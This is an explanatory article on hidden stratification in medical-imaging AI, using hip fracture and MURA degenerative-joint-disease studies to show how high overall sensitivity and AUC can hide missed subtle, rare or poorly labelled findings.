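# Why deep-learning diagnosis misses subtle and rare findings: evidence from hip fracture and degenerative disease radiographs

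## How can a classifier with excellent overall accuracy miss a whole group of patients?

Deep-learning diagnosis uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to detect disease in medical images. On radiographs (X-ray images), the network often answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a hip is fractured or a wrist looks abnormal. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported a network that detected hip fractures about as well as radiologists did. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network trained on the same hospital's images did noticeably worse on certain kinds of fracture, some hard to see and others uncommon. Both results can be true of one network, mostly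 for arithmetic reasons, and explaining them requires a few basic measures.

### From labels to a yes or no

Developers begin with a collection of images and a label for each one. *MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known public set of 40,561 radiographs of the arm, from shoulder to finger, grouped into 14,863 studies. Each study contains all the views from one examination. Radiologists at Stanford Hospital had labelled each study only as "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. When the team reviewed the written reports for 100 abnormal studies, they found fractures in 53, hardware such as plates and screws in 48, degenerative joint disease (wear-related change, or osteoarthritis) in 35 and other findings in 29, with more than one in some studies. In training, all of these findings had the same label, "abnormal".

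The network takes in an image and puts out a score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the study is abnormal. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which for each image in MURA was

L = −w₁ · y · log p − w₀ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here *y* is 1 if the label is "abnormal" and 0 if it is "normal". For an abnormal study, only the first term counts, and the penalty grows as *p* approaches 0. The weights w₁ and w₀ compensate for unequal numbers of normal and abnormal images. w₁ is the share of normal images among those of the same body part, and w₀ is the share of abnormal ones, so each image with the scarcer label counts for more. The formula does not distinguish between types of abnormality, so a faint bony spur and a steel plate in the same joint carry equal weight. A network can therefore greatly reduce its average penalty on plentiful, obvious cases alone.

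To turn a classifier's score into a diagnosis, someone has to choose an operating point, the score above which the output counts as positive. Rajpurkar and colleagues averaged the scores of all views in a study and counted the study as positive if the average was above 0.5. A lower threshold would find more disease but also raise more false alarms.

Suppose a hospital tries out a hip fracture classifier on 5,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a fracture. The counts below are invented.

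| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 961 | 39 | 1,000 |
| No fracture | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 961 of 1,000 (96%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged, here 3,920 of 4,000 (98%). Accuracy is the share of correct answers across both rows, here 4,881 of 5,000 (nearly 98%).

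All three figures depend on the operating point. Researchers describe a model across all operating points with the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut, and they report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. The MURA network had an AUC of 0.929, with a sensitivity of 0.815 and a specificity of 0.887 at its cut of 0.5. The hip network of Gale and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.994, at the time the highest they knew of for any large-scale medical task. They reported the network's results at two operating points, with sensitivities of 92% and 95%. The AUC is the same for both, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many fractures the installed system will miss.

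### Three things called "prevalence"

The word "rare" causes trouble in this field because prevalence has three meanings, and each calls for a different remedy.

Clinicians usually use "prevalence" to mean the share of patients who have the disease. In Gale and colleagues' test set, from the emergency department of the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 19% of patients had a hip fracture. This share affects how far a doctor can trust a positive result. In the table, 961 of the 1,041 flagged patients, or 92%, have a fracture. If a clinic where only 2% of patients have a fracture used the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 5,000 patients would yield 96 true alarms and 98 false ones, so a positive result would be correct only about half the time.

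*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early cancerous change in the gullet, calls such differences between development and clinic prevalence shift and treats them as a separate hazard. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) documents the resulting problems across 30 medical image tasks: scores that no longer match real probabilities, poorly chosen decision thresholds and misleading performance figures. In one illustration, the diseased share falls from half to a tenth while sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a score computed from all four cells of a table like the one above, drops from 0.70 to 0.56.

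Developers also use "prevalence" to mean the proportion of positives in the training set, which need not match the proportion in any clinic. In the Adelaide training images, about 12% of patients had fractures, because the set included inpatients and outpatients as well as emergency cases. In MURA, 38% of the training studies were abnormal. Developers can change this balance by adding or dropping images, or by weighting the penalty for errors as the MURA team did.

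Subclass prevalence is the share of a class's examples that belong to one subclass. The class is the label the model learns ("fracture"), and a subclass is a distinct kind of case within it ("undisplaced fracture", a break whose pieces have not moved apart). If 6 of every 100 fracture images show a subtle fracture, the subclass prevalence is 6%, whether fractures make up 12% of the dataset or half of it. Missed groups of patients are a problem of subclass prevalence. The usual corrections for scarce positives don't change it, because doubling the weight of every fracture image still leaves subtle fractures as 6% of the fractures.

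### Why the overall figure hides the loss

Let *p*ₖ be the share of true cases that belong to subclass *k*, and *s*ₖ the model's sensitivity on that subclass. Out of *N* true cases, *N p*ₖ belong to subclass *k*, and the model flags *N p*ₖ*s*ₖ of them. Adding up the subclasses and dividing by *N* gives the overall sensitivity:

S = Σ pₖ sₖ

Overall sensitivity is therefore a weighted mean, and the weights are the subclass prevalences. Suppose that 6% of fractures are subtle, roughly the share in the Adelaide images, that the model misses half of these, and that it finds 99% of the rest. Then

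S = 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

Of the 1,000 fractures in the table, 60 are subtle, and the model finds 30 of them. It finds about 931 of the other 940, so its overall sensitivity is 96%. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that subtle fractures account for 30 of the 39 misses, or that a patient with one has a 50% chance of going home undiagnosed if nobody else looks at the film.

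A weak subclass lowers overall sensitivity by its prevalence times the gap between its sensitivity and that of the remaining cases. Here that is 0.06 × 0.49, or 2.9 percentage points. Even a model that missed every subtle fracture would have a sensitivity of 93%. Sampling error can easily hide differences of this size. Gale and colleagues tested their network on a fairly large set of 348 fractures, yet at the more sensitive of their two settings the 95% confidence interval ran from 92% to 97%, wide enough to contain a three-point loss.

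Other summary measures do not help much. Specificity is calculated only from people without a fracture, so it cannot reveal missed fractures. The AUC follows the same formula as sensitivity, provided that every subclass is compared with the same negatives. If the AUC is 0.90 for subtle fractures and 0.999 for the rest, the overall value is 0.993, almost exactly what the Adelaide network achieved. Accuracy hides the misses even more because it also counts the healthy patients, and the 30 missed subtle fractures are only 0.6% of the 5,000 patients.

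High overall sensitivity can hide a model's failures on a subclass only if that subclass is small. If 40% of fractures were subtle and the model again missed half of them, overall sensitivity would fall to 79%, which would prompt an investigation.

Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, recommend that developers evaluate each relevant subset separately and make each one large enough to give a meaningful result. Subsets that large are hard to collect. If a classifier finds 30 of 60 subtle fractures, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to them runs from roughly 37% to 63%, and at this prevalence a study would need 1,000 fractures in all to include those 60.

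### The older idea of spectrum effects

Epidemiologists met a version of this problem long before neural networks read radiographs. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, wanted to know why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an enthusiastic welcome. One reason they gave was that the studies had enrolled too narrow a range of patients, with and without the disease, which made the tests look better than they were. (The other was that investigators had not kept the reading of the test independent of the true diagnosis.)

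*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) examined the urine dipstick, a quick test for urinary infection, in 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. The dipstick's sensitivity was 0.92 among patients whose symptoms made infection likely and 0.56 among the others, though the second figure had a very wide margin of error. The paper suggests that such variation in patients may explain why earlier studies of the dipstick differed. *Spectrum bias* (2008) points out that studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, as in the formula above, while a general practitioner needs to know how the test performs in the patient's subgroup.

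Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present. Every test has some measurement error, and the people it misclassifies are those near the dividing line. In their simulations, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in one population, and 98% and 99% in another, although 20% of people in each had the disease. The populations differed in how many people were close to the line. A hairline crack in the neck of the femur is close to the line and a bone in several pieces is far from it, so a test set with many shattered hips will overstate the accuracy of any reader, human or machine.

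Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because a test's performance really does vary between patient groups, even in a faultless study.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this origin. Their term, hidden stratification, means that a class contains unlabelled subclasses on which a model may perform very differently. In their example, a "lung cancer" label covers both solid tumours and hazier, subsolid ones, and both central and peripheral growths. The subclasses are hidden because nobody has recorded them, so nobody can compute the *s*ₖ in the formula, even on a carefully separated test set.

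A dipstick's chemistry is fixed before the first patient arrives, so a change in the mix of patients alters only its measured performance. A classifier, by contrast, learns from a mix of patients, and the subclasses in its training set and the number of examples of each shape what it can detect at all. Medical datasets represent these subclasses unevenly. Oakden-Rayner (2022), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, points out that a dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of cases but only hundreds or tens of examples of a given pathology, and that these tend to reflect only its most common variants.

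Drawing on earlier machine-learning work, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four characteristics of a subclass that could degrade a model's performance on it. The first two are low prevalence and poor labels, which leave the network with few examples or many wrongly labelled ones. The third is subtle discriminative features, meaning that the visible signs separating a case from normal are small, faint or easily confused with normal anatomy. These signs are harder to learn, and ordinary training tends to produce a model that does well on the easy cases. The fourth is spurious correlates, which are image features that go with the diagnosis in the data without being signs of the disease. The standard example is a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain will do badly on the patients who most need the diagnosis, because they have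 not yet received one.

Rarity, bad labels, faint signs and misleading cues are possible causes, and they can easily occur together in one subclass. The last three may lower sensitivity on a subclass of any size. Rarity helps to cause the failure and also helps to hide it, because a small subclass has little effect on the average.

The experiments by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and the networks they used, are now old, but the problem persists. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes systematic performance gaps that go unnoticed when developers evaluate their models, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the patient data available to developers. In breast imaging, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that classifiers were more likely to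 miss architectural distortion, a puckering of the tissue without a distinct lump, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

Such an adjustment rules out some rival explanations, but it cannot show whether the models failed because the sign is faint or because they were trained on too few examples. Separating the causes requires data in which at least one of them is absent. Poor labels are nearly absent from the Adelaide hip images, since Gale and colleagues put the accuracy of their test labels above 99.9% after repeated expert review.

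## What did the hip fracture studies find?

The labels were so accurate that a fracture recorded as missed was probably a real error by the Adelaide network, not a labelling mistake. Two publications break down the network's results by type of fracture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) covered 643 fractures. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) also compared the network with radiologists and examined its mistakes one by one. The studies still matter because a radiologist sorted the fractures by hand, which few research groups had done, although error rates from a 2017 network are no guide to the products that hospitals buy now.

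### The hip on a radiograph

The upper end of the thigh bone (the femur) has a round head, which sits in the socket of the pelvis, and a short neck, which joins the head to the shaft. Two bony knobs, the greater and lesser trochanters, sit where the neck meets the shaft. Radiologists name a hip fracture after where it crosses the bone. A subcapital fracture runs just below the head, a cervical fracture crosses the neck, a pertrochanteric fracture passes through the trochanters, and a subtrochanteric fracture crosses the shaft just beneath them. Subcapital and cervical fractures lie inside the joint capsule and can cut off the blood supply to the femoral head, which is partly why surgeons treat them differently from the others.

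Displacement is the distance the pieces of a broken bone have moved from their proper position. On a radiograph, the bone's dense outer shell, the cortex, appears as a bright line along each edge, and displacement breaks that line into a step. In the 2022 audit, the most displaced part of a fracture determined its grade. "Subtle" meant no cortical step or a minimal one, "mild" meant a step of up to the thickness of the cortex, "moderate" meant up to half the width of the bone, and "severe" meant more than half. A comminuted fracture, one with several fragments, could have any grade.

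"Subtle" therefore describes the position of the broken pieces, not how hard the fracture was to see. The two usually go together, since a fracture without a step may show only as a thin line across the bone, or not at all. The 2020 paper uses the same grade names without defining them, but the same radiologist labelled the fractures in both studies, so the meanings presumably match.

Doctors also check Shenton's line, a smooth arc along the underside of the femoral neck and the lower edge of the pubic bone. A break in the arc suggests a displaced fracture, but an undisplaced fracture can leave it intact.

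### The Adelaide network

The classifier is a DenseNet, an image network in which each layer receives the output of many earlier layers, not just the previous one. It has 172 layers and about 1.4 million adjustable values. According to the audit, its development set held 45,786 single-hip images, of which 4,861 (11%) showed a fracture.

Gale and colleagues used three small networks to prepare the images. One selected the frontal views, another located the neck of the femur, and the third removed hips with metal implants. Cropping around the neck reduced each image from more than 3,000 pixels a side to 1,024 without lowering the resolution, which preserved fine detail in the bone. Ready-made networks that required lower-resolution images had an AUC 0.035 lower on the validation data, although they also differed from the DenseNet in other ways. The metal filter removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip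 images, more than a quarter, so the results don't apply to hips that already contain a plate, screw or artificial joint.

The first labels came from surgical records and a keyword search of radiology reports, and about 95% of them were correct. The team trained a network on these labels, and a radiologist reviewed the images that the network classified as fractures but the labels did not. This was efficient because most of the labelling errors were fractures missing from the records. After several rounds, and one review of the labelled fractures that the network had missed, the labels were almost perfect. The radiologist had examined only 3,371 cases.

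During training, the network also learned to classify fractures as inside or outside the joint capsule. This gave it some guidance about location but none about displacement, so "subtle" fractures were a fully hidden subclass.

### Sensitivity by type of fracture

The first four columns below give the 2020 results in full. The number of missed fractures is calculated from the published sensitivity and count, then rounded to a whole number. The exact binomial confidence intervals are calculated from these rounded numbers.

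| Type of fracture | Fractures | Share of all | Sensitivity | Missed (approx.) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 1.00 | 0.981 | 12 | 97–99% |
| Subcapital | 169 | 0.26 | 0.987 | 2 | 96–100% |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.13 | 0.911 | 7 | 83–96% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 1 | 98–100% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.05 | 0.957 | 1 | 82–100% |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.06 | 0.900 | 4 | 75–97% |
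| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.29 | 0.983 | 3 | 95–100% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0 | 98–100% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.36 | 0.996 | 1 | 98–100% |
| Comminuted | 169 | 0.26 | 1.000 | 0 | 98–100% |

The model's sensitivity was significantly lower than its overall sensitivity only for subtle fractures and cervical fractures (p < 0.01). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took this as support for the idea that faint signs and low subclass prevalence can both contribute to missed fractures.

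As a radiologist would expect, the network missed more of the less displaced fractures. It missed about one in ten of those with little or no step, about one in sixty of the mildly displaced ones, and almost none of the rest. The results by location are harder to interpret. The network missed a larger share of cervical fractures than of subcapital ones, which lie right beside them and are about twice as common. But its sensitivity was higher for subtrochanteric fractures, the rarest group, than for cervical ones. There were only 29 subtrochanteric fractures, of which it missed about one, so its true sensitivity for them could be almost anything above 82%.

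The paper sorts the same fractures by location and by displacement but does not report how the two groupings overlap. All four missed subtle fractures could be among the seven missed cervical ones, in which case both results would reflect the same weakness.

### How firm are these gaps?

The evidence for a weakness on subtle fractures comes from about four missed patients, and the evidence for a weakness on cervical fractures from about seven. These numbers are approximate because the published rates do not correspond to whole numbers out of the published counts. Finding 34 of 38 subtle fractures would give 0.895, not 0.900, and finding 74 of 81 cervical fractures would give 0.914, not 0.911. No whole number out of 29 gives 0.957, but 22 out of 23 does, so the calculation may have left out some images.

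There is a larger discrepancy in the displacement rows. The four grades cover all 643 fractures, so their weighted mean should equal the overall sensitivity of 0.981. Instead it is 0.988, which corresponds to about eight misses rather than 12. The four locations cover 598 fractures and do average 0.981. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. A difference of four misses is small in a set of 643 fractures, but it is about as large as the total number of misses in the subtle group.

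Chance is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for the gaps. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the network were equally good at detecting all types of fracture. With the rounded counts, comparing each group with all the remaining fractures gives a p-value of about 0.004 for subtle fractures and 0.0002 for cervical ones. Both would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine groups, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. But if the network had found one more subtle fracture, the p-value for that group would have been about 0.02, which is above the corrected threshold.

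The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. The 90% sensitivity for subtle fractures is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 38 patients. The true figure could plausibly be 97%, hardly different from the average, or 75%, which would mean missing one patient in four. For cervical fractures, the range is 83% to 96%.

The operating point adds another uncertainty. The 2020 paper doesn't report the threshold that produced its sensitivity of 0.981 or the corresponding specificity, and both settings in the original 2017 study had lower sensitivities. At the audit's threshold of 0.62, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.945 on a validation set with 640 fractures from the same emergency department. That means about 35 missed fractures, compared with 12 at a sensitivity of 0.981. (The audit's table of dataset characteristics lists only 356 fractures,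 which would mean about 20 misses, and the published confidence interval is about as wide as that smaller number would produce.) If the two sets of fractures are largely the same, the network's sensitivity for subtle fractures at the audit's stricter threshold was at most 0.900, but neither paper reports the actual figure.

### Why the AUC barely registered the problem

The sensitivities differed significantly, but the AUCs did not. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared the AUCs using the DeLong test, the standard test for whether two AUCs differ by more than chance, and found p > 0.05 for both groups.

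The AUC does not depend on the cutoff, so a missed fracture barely lowers it if that fracture still outscored nearly all of the unbroken hips. Suppose that each of the seven missed cervical fractures outscored 95% of the unbroken hips and that the other 74 outscored every one. The AUC for cervical fractures would then be (74 + 7 × 0.95) / 81, or 0.996, even though the network missed 9% of them. A test based on 81 fractures, or on 38, is very unlikely to distinguish 0.996 from 0.994. The non-significant result therefore does not contradict the significant one, and it gives no reason to think that the subgroups are safe.

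The paper also reports sensitivity at a specificity of 0.50, where the cut is so low that the network wrongly flags half of all unbroken hips. No hospital would run it that way, since it would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms in the audit's validation set, but the result separates near misses from complete failures. Sensitivity for cervical fractures rises to 1.00, so every cervical fracture outscored at least half of the unbroken hips. The network had detected something in the cervical fractures it missed at the original cut, and a lower cut would catch them but produce more false alarms.

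For subtle fractures, sensitivity rises only to 0.95, so the network still misses about two of the 38. It scored those two lower than a typical unbroken hip, so no usable operating point can recover them. The frontal film may show no sign of these fractures. The team's labels drew on surgery and follow-up scans as well as the film, so the group could include occult fractures, which nobody can see on the first radiograph and doctors find later by CT, MRI or follow-up.

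Those two fractures also limit the group's AUC to at most (36 + 2 × 0.5) / 38, or 0.974, even if the other 36 scored higher than every unbroken hip.

### The network against five radiologists

For the 2022 audit, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew 200 fractures and 200 unbroken hips at random from the validation set. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read all 400 on diagnostic-quality screens, with no clinical information except that the patient had come to an emergency department. Their summary AUC was 0.969 (95% confidence interval 0.960 to 0.978). Eight other readers, some of them not radiologists, used ordinary screens and did worse. The network's AUC was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988 to 0.999). At its threshold of 0.62, it found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the unbroken hips, with nine missed fractures and one false alarm.

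The scoring rule accounts for part of the network's lead. Each radiologist chose between "definitely fracture", "likely fracture, needs further imaging", "likely not a fracture, needs further imaging" and "no fracture", and only the first counted as positive. The team chose this rule to see whether the network could spare patients a further scan. But the rule counts a faint fracture as missed even when the radiologist suspects it and correctly asks for a CT. When the team also counted "likely fracture" as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

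The results by type of fracture were as follows.

| Type of fracture | Fractures | AUC, network | AUC, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mildly displaced | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderately displaced | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Comminuted | 75 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Subcapital | 66 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Cervical | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
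| Pertrochanteric | 105 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| Subtrochanteric | 6 | 0.970 | 0.968 |

The radiologists had a higher AUC than the network only for subtle fractures. The network's three lowest AUCs were for subtle, subtrochanteric and cervical fractures, the same three groups that had the lowest sensitivities in 2020. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not an independent replication because both results come from the same network and the same hospital's archive, and probably from many of the same patients.

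Nine subtle fractures are too few to support much of a conclusion. Each one accounts for a ninth of the group's AUC, so a single fracture that scored lower than 32 of the 200 unbroken hips would explain the whole gap of 0.018 between the network and the radiologists. The radiologists' AUC was also lower for severely displaced fractures (0.946) than for subtle ones (0.982), and it is hard to believe that they did worse on the more obvious fractures. The summary method treats each reader as a separate diagnostic study and fits one curve through their results. With five readers who make few errors, that curve is probably unstable in small groups, so the result is weak evidence that radiologists beat the network on subtle fractures.

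### "No obviously aberrant model behaviour"

In their summary of the planned subgroup results, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues pointed out that the AUC for fractures inside the joint capsule, where treatment differs, had not dropped substantially. The network did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. Two years earlier, a team with some of the same members had presented weaknesses of the same network as evidence of a clinically relevant failure.

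The two readings are compatible because the comparisons differ. The 2020 paper found that the network missed subtle and cervical fractures more often than fractures in general. The audit compared the network with people reading the same images, and fractures that are hard for the network tend to be hard for people too. The audit's comparison is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to use the network alongside its radiologists, but the 2020 paper's comparison matters more for a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will see until the next morning.

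The audit is weak evidence, though, that the network detects subtle fractures reliably. If its true sensitivity for them were 90%, it would still have a 39% chance of finding all nine, so the reader study could hardly have confirmed or refuted the earlier result. The published subgroup table also gives AUCs but no sensitivities, and the AUC had not shown the difference in 2020. "No obviously aberrant behaviour" is a fair description of the table, but the table does not rule out a weakness, and the team did not claim that it did. They ran no significance tests on the subgroups and described the analysis as a search for possible trouble. In the thesis that includes the audit, Oakden-Rayner treats such findings as leads that need confirmation in a large enough sample.

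### Errors outside the planned groups

The audit's clearest failures appeared only when a radiologist looked for what the network's errors had in common. Several involved abnormal bone. The team rechecked all 400 images and found six hips with either a severely deformed femoral head or Paget's disease, a disorder that leaves bone enlarged and coarse in texture. The network was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of the whole set. Two of these errors were missed fractures, and the third was the network's only false positive in the reader study.

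Three errors in six cases give a confidence interval from 12% to 88%, so the error rate is very uncertain. A significance test would be misleading because the team defined the group after seeing the mistakes. Still, these six hips made up 1.5% of the images and 30% of the errors. Unlike a hairline fracture, Paget's disease is often conspicuous. An unusual background seems to have made it harder for the network to recognize a normal hip. Rarity is a plausible cause, though the audit does not report how many such hips were in the training set.

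Another of the nine missed fractures was badly displaced. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner calls it "an extremely obvious fracture" and says that only the audit revealed these problems. The team investigated using saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, and rarely the outer edge, even where the outer cortex was plainly broken. In the missed case, the outer edge was disrupted, but the inner edge still formed a plausible unbroken arc. This false Shenton's line may have led the network to score the hip as intact. The team offered this only as a possibility, since it rests on one image and saliency maps have known failings.

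The same fracture illustrates how a network can rank fractures almost perfectly, as measured by AUC, and still miss one. The network's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If this fracture belonged to either group, as its description suggests, it must have scored higher than all but a handful of the 200 unbroken hips. The network still classified the hip as unbroken because the score was below the cutoff of 0.62.

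### The same cut at another hospital

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the network, without retraining it, on 81 hip images from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. At the 0.62 cutoff, however, the network missed 10 of 40 fractures, which lowered sensitivity from 95.5% to 75.0%. Specificity was 100%. The confidence interval for sensitivity is wide (59% to 87%) because there were so few fractures, but even its upper end is well below the Adelaide figure. The team judged that the drop would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford.

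The network could still rank the Stanford hips, but its scores for fractures were lower than before. To bring sensitivity back above 95%, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity to 87.8%. They chose the new threshold after seeing the results, so a hospital that set its own threshold on one group of patients would probably do somewhat worse on the next. Oakden-Rayner admits in the thesis to having no reasonable explanation for the lower scores. A different mix of fracture locations does not explain them, since 45% of the Stanford fractures were in the femoral neck, almost the same share as in the Adelaide reader study.

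When all scores fall, the fractures that scored just above the cutoff are the first to be missed. In Adelaide, low scores were most common among subtle and cervical fractures, so these would seem the most likely to be missed after such a shift. The audit does not break down the 10 Stanford misses by location or displacement, so nobody can check whether this happened there.

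## What do radiographs of degenerative joint disease add?

Only 6% of the Adelaide fractures were subtle, so the hip studies cannot show whether the network missed some subtle fractures because their signs were faint or because it had few examples to learn from. Degenerative joint disease is a better test because its early signs are faint but the disease is common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied it in the same 2020 paper, using the MURA arm radiographs.

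### What "normal" meant at Stanford

MURA's "normal" and "abnormal" labels come from Stanford's routine reporting between 2001 and 2012. A radiologist later reviewed 714 of the studies and recorded what each one showed. Measured against this review, label sensitivity, the share of truly abnormal cases originally labelled abnormal, was 92% for fractures and 85% for metalwork, but only 60% for degenerative disease.

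These omissions may be deliberate. Radiologists write reports to answer a question from the doctor who ordered the film. If a 75-year-old falls on an outstretched hand, the doctor wants to know whether the wrist is broken. The radiologist may also see a narrowed joint at the base of the thumb, but this is common at that age and won't change the treatment that day, so the radiologist may report only that there is no fracture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. If so, labels from clinical work will be least reliable for the findings that radiologists consider least important.

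The patient's age also affects what radiologists report, since narrowing they might not mention in an older patient would deserve a mention in a 30-year-old. A network given only the film may therefore be trained on two nearly identical joints with opposite labels. Some of its apparent errors on worn joints may reproduce the radiologists' view of what was worth reporting.

A result in the original MURA paper may have the same origin. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared three radiologists with the majority vote of three others, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on wrists but only between 0.30 and 0.41 on fingers. Wear is common in the small joints of the fingers, and two radiologists can see the same bony spur and disagree about whether it makes the study abnormal. However, Rajpurkar and colleagues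 did not investigate why agreement was lower on fingers.

### Common but poorly detected

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a 169-layer DenseNet on 13,942 studies with the original labels and tested it on the other 714. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metalwork and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The subclass AUCs differed significantly from the overall AUC (p < 0.05), unlike in the hip study.

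| Finding | Share of cases | Label sensitivity | Sensitivity at 0.50 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Metalwork | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Degenerative disease | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All abnormal studies | – | – | 0.93 |

Even at this very low cut, the network missed one in five cases of degenerative disease, although it found all of the metalwork.

Rarity cannot explain this, because the network detected degenerative disease worst even though it was the most common of the three findings. The network was best at detecting metalwork, which was the least common. A small subclass can be detected well if its members are easy to recognize, and metal is denser than anything else on a radiograph, so it shows up as a bright shape with sharp edges. Metalwork also had less accurate labels than fractures did, so a moderate number of wrong labels did not prevent good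 detection either.

The 11% figure for metalwork may be too low, though. Rajpurkar and colleagues had found metalwork in 48 of the 100 reports they checked. The later review may have recorded only one finding per study, so that a plated fracture counted only as a fracture. That would fit with the three shares adding up to less than 1. If so, the training set contained far more metalwork than 11% suggests, and the network's success with it is weaker evidence that rarity can be harmless.

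The share for degenerative disease is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If 43% of the abnormal cases had an AUC of 0.76, the overall AUC could be at most 0.43 × 0.76 + 0.57 × 1, or 0.90, even if the network ranked every other case perfectly, but the paper reports 0.91. Similarly, the overall sensitivity could be at most 0.91, but the reported value is 0.93. The overall figures probably come from a different mix of cases. Perhaps the original labels, which omit much of the degenerative disease, determined which cases counted as abnormal. Degenerative disease was common by either count, however, since it also appeared in 35 of the 100 reports.

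The experiment cannot show whether faint signs or bad labels caused the poor result, because degenerative disease had both. A network trained with 40% of worn joints labelled normal would learn to give such joints low scores, however clear the signs were. But a slightly narrowed joint or a small spur would be hard to detect even with perfect labels, especially after the developers had shrunk the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected both causes to matter and did not try to separate them.

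They also considered this failure clinically minor, because degenerative disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding and seldom leads to rapid complications. That seems right for a system that sorts emergency films, but the failure would matter more in an arthritis clinic. According to RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, orthopedists rely on knee radiographs to identify candidates for surgery, and the severity they record can affect a patient's eligibility for treatment and clinical trials.

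Researchers still develop networks on MURA. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays*, published in July 2026, describes a model that reached an accuracy of 0.880 on the wrist studies. If such figures are measured against the original labels, they can hide missed wear, because a network that misses a worn joint labeled "normal" is counted as correct.

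### Grading wear on purpose

Better evidence comes from studies in which experts looked for wear in every joint. Most of these studies use a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957. The grader looks for a narrowed joint space, bony spurs and dense bone beneath the cartilage, then assigns a grade from 0 to 4. *Stacked Ensemble of Fine-Tuned CNNs for Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading* (2025) describes grade 0 as no disease, grade 1 as doubtful disease and grade 2 as minimal disease, in which the joint space may be narrower. Grade 3 is moderate disease with noticeable narrowing, and grade 4 is severe disease.

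The scale runs roughly from the faintest signs to the most obvious, and each dataset has a known number of joints at each grade. Researchers can therefore check whether a network does worst on the grades with the faintest signs or on those with the fewest examples. The usual measure is sensitivity for each grade, which is the share of joints with that grade to which the network also assigns that grade. Errors on this measure can include overcalls as well as missed disease, such as when the network assigns grade 2 to a grade 1 knee.

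Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade*, removed rarity as a factor by collecting exactly 3,000 knee images of each grade from one hospital, with labels that at least two radiologists had agreed on. They trained three different networks, and all three did worst on grade 1. The best network had a sensitivity of 54% for grade 1 and 73% for grade 2. With 300 test images per grade, the 95% confidence intervals are 48–59% and 68–78%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

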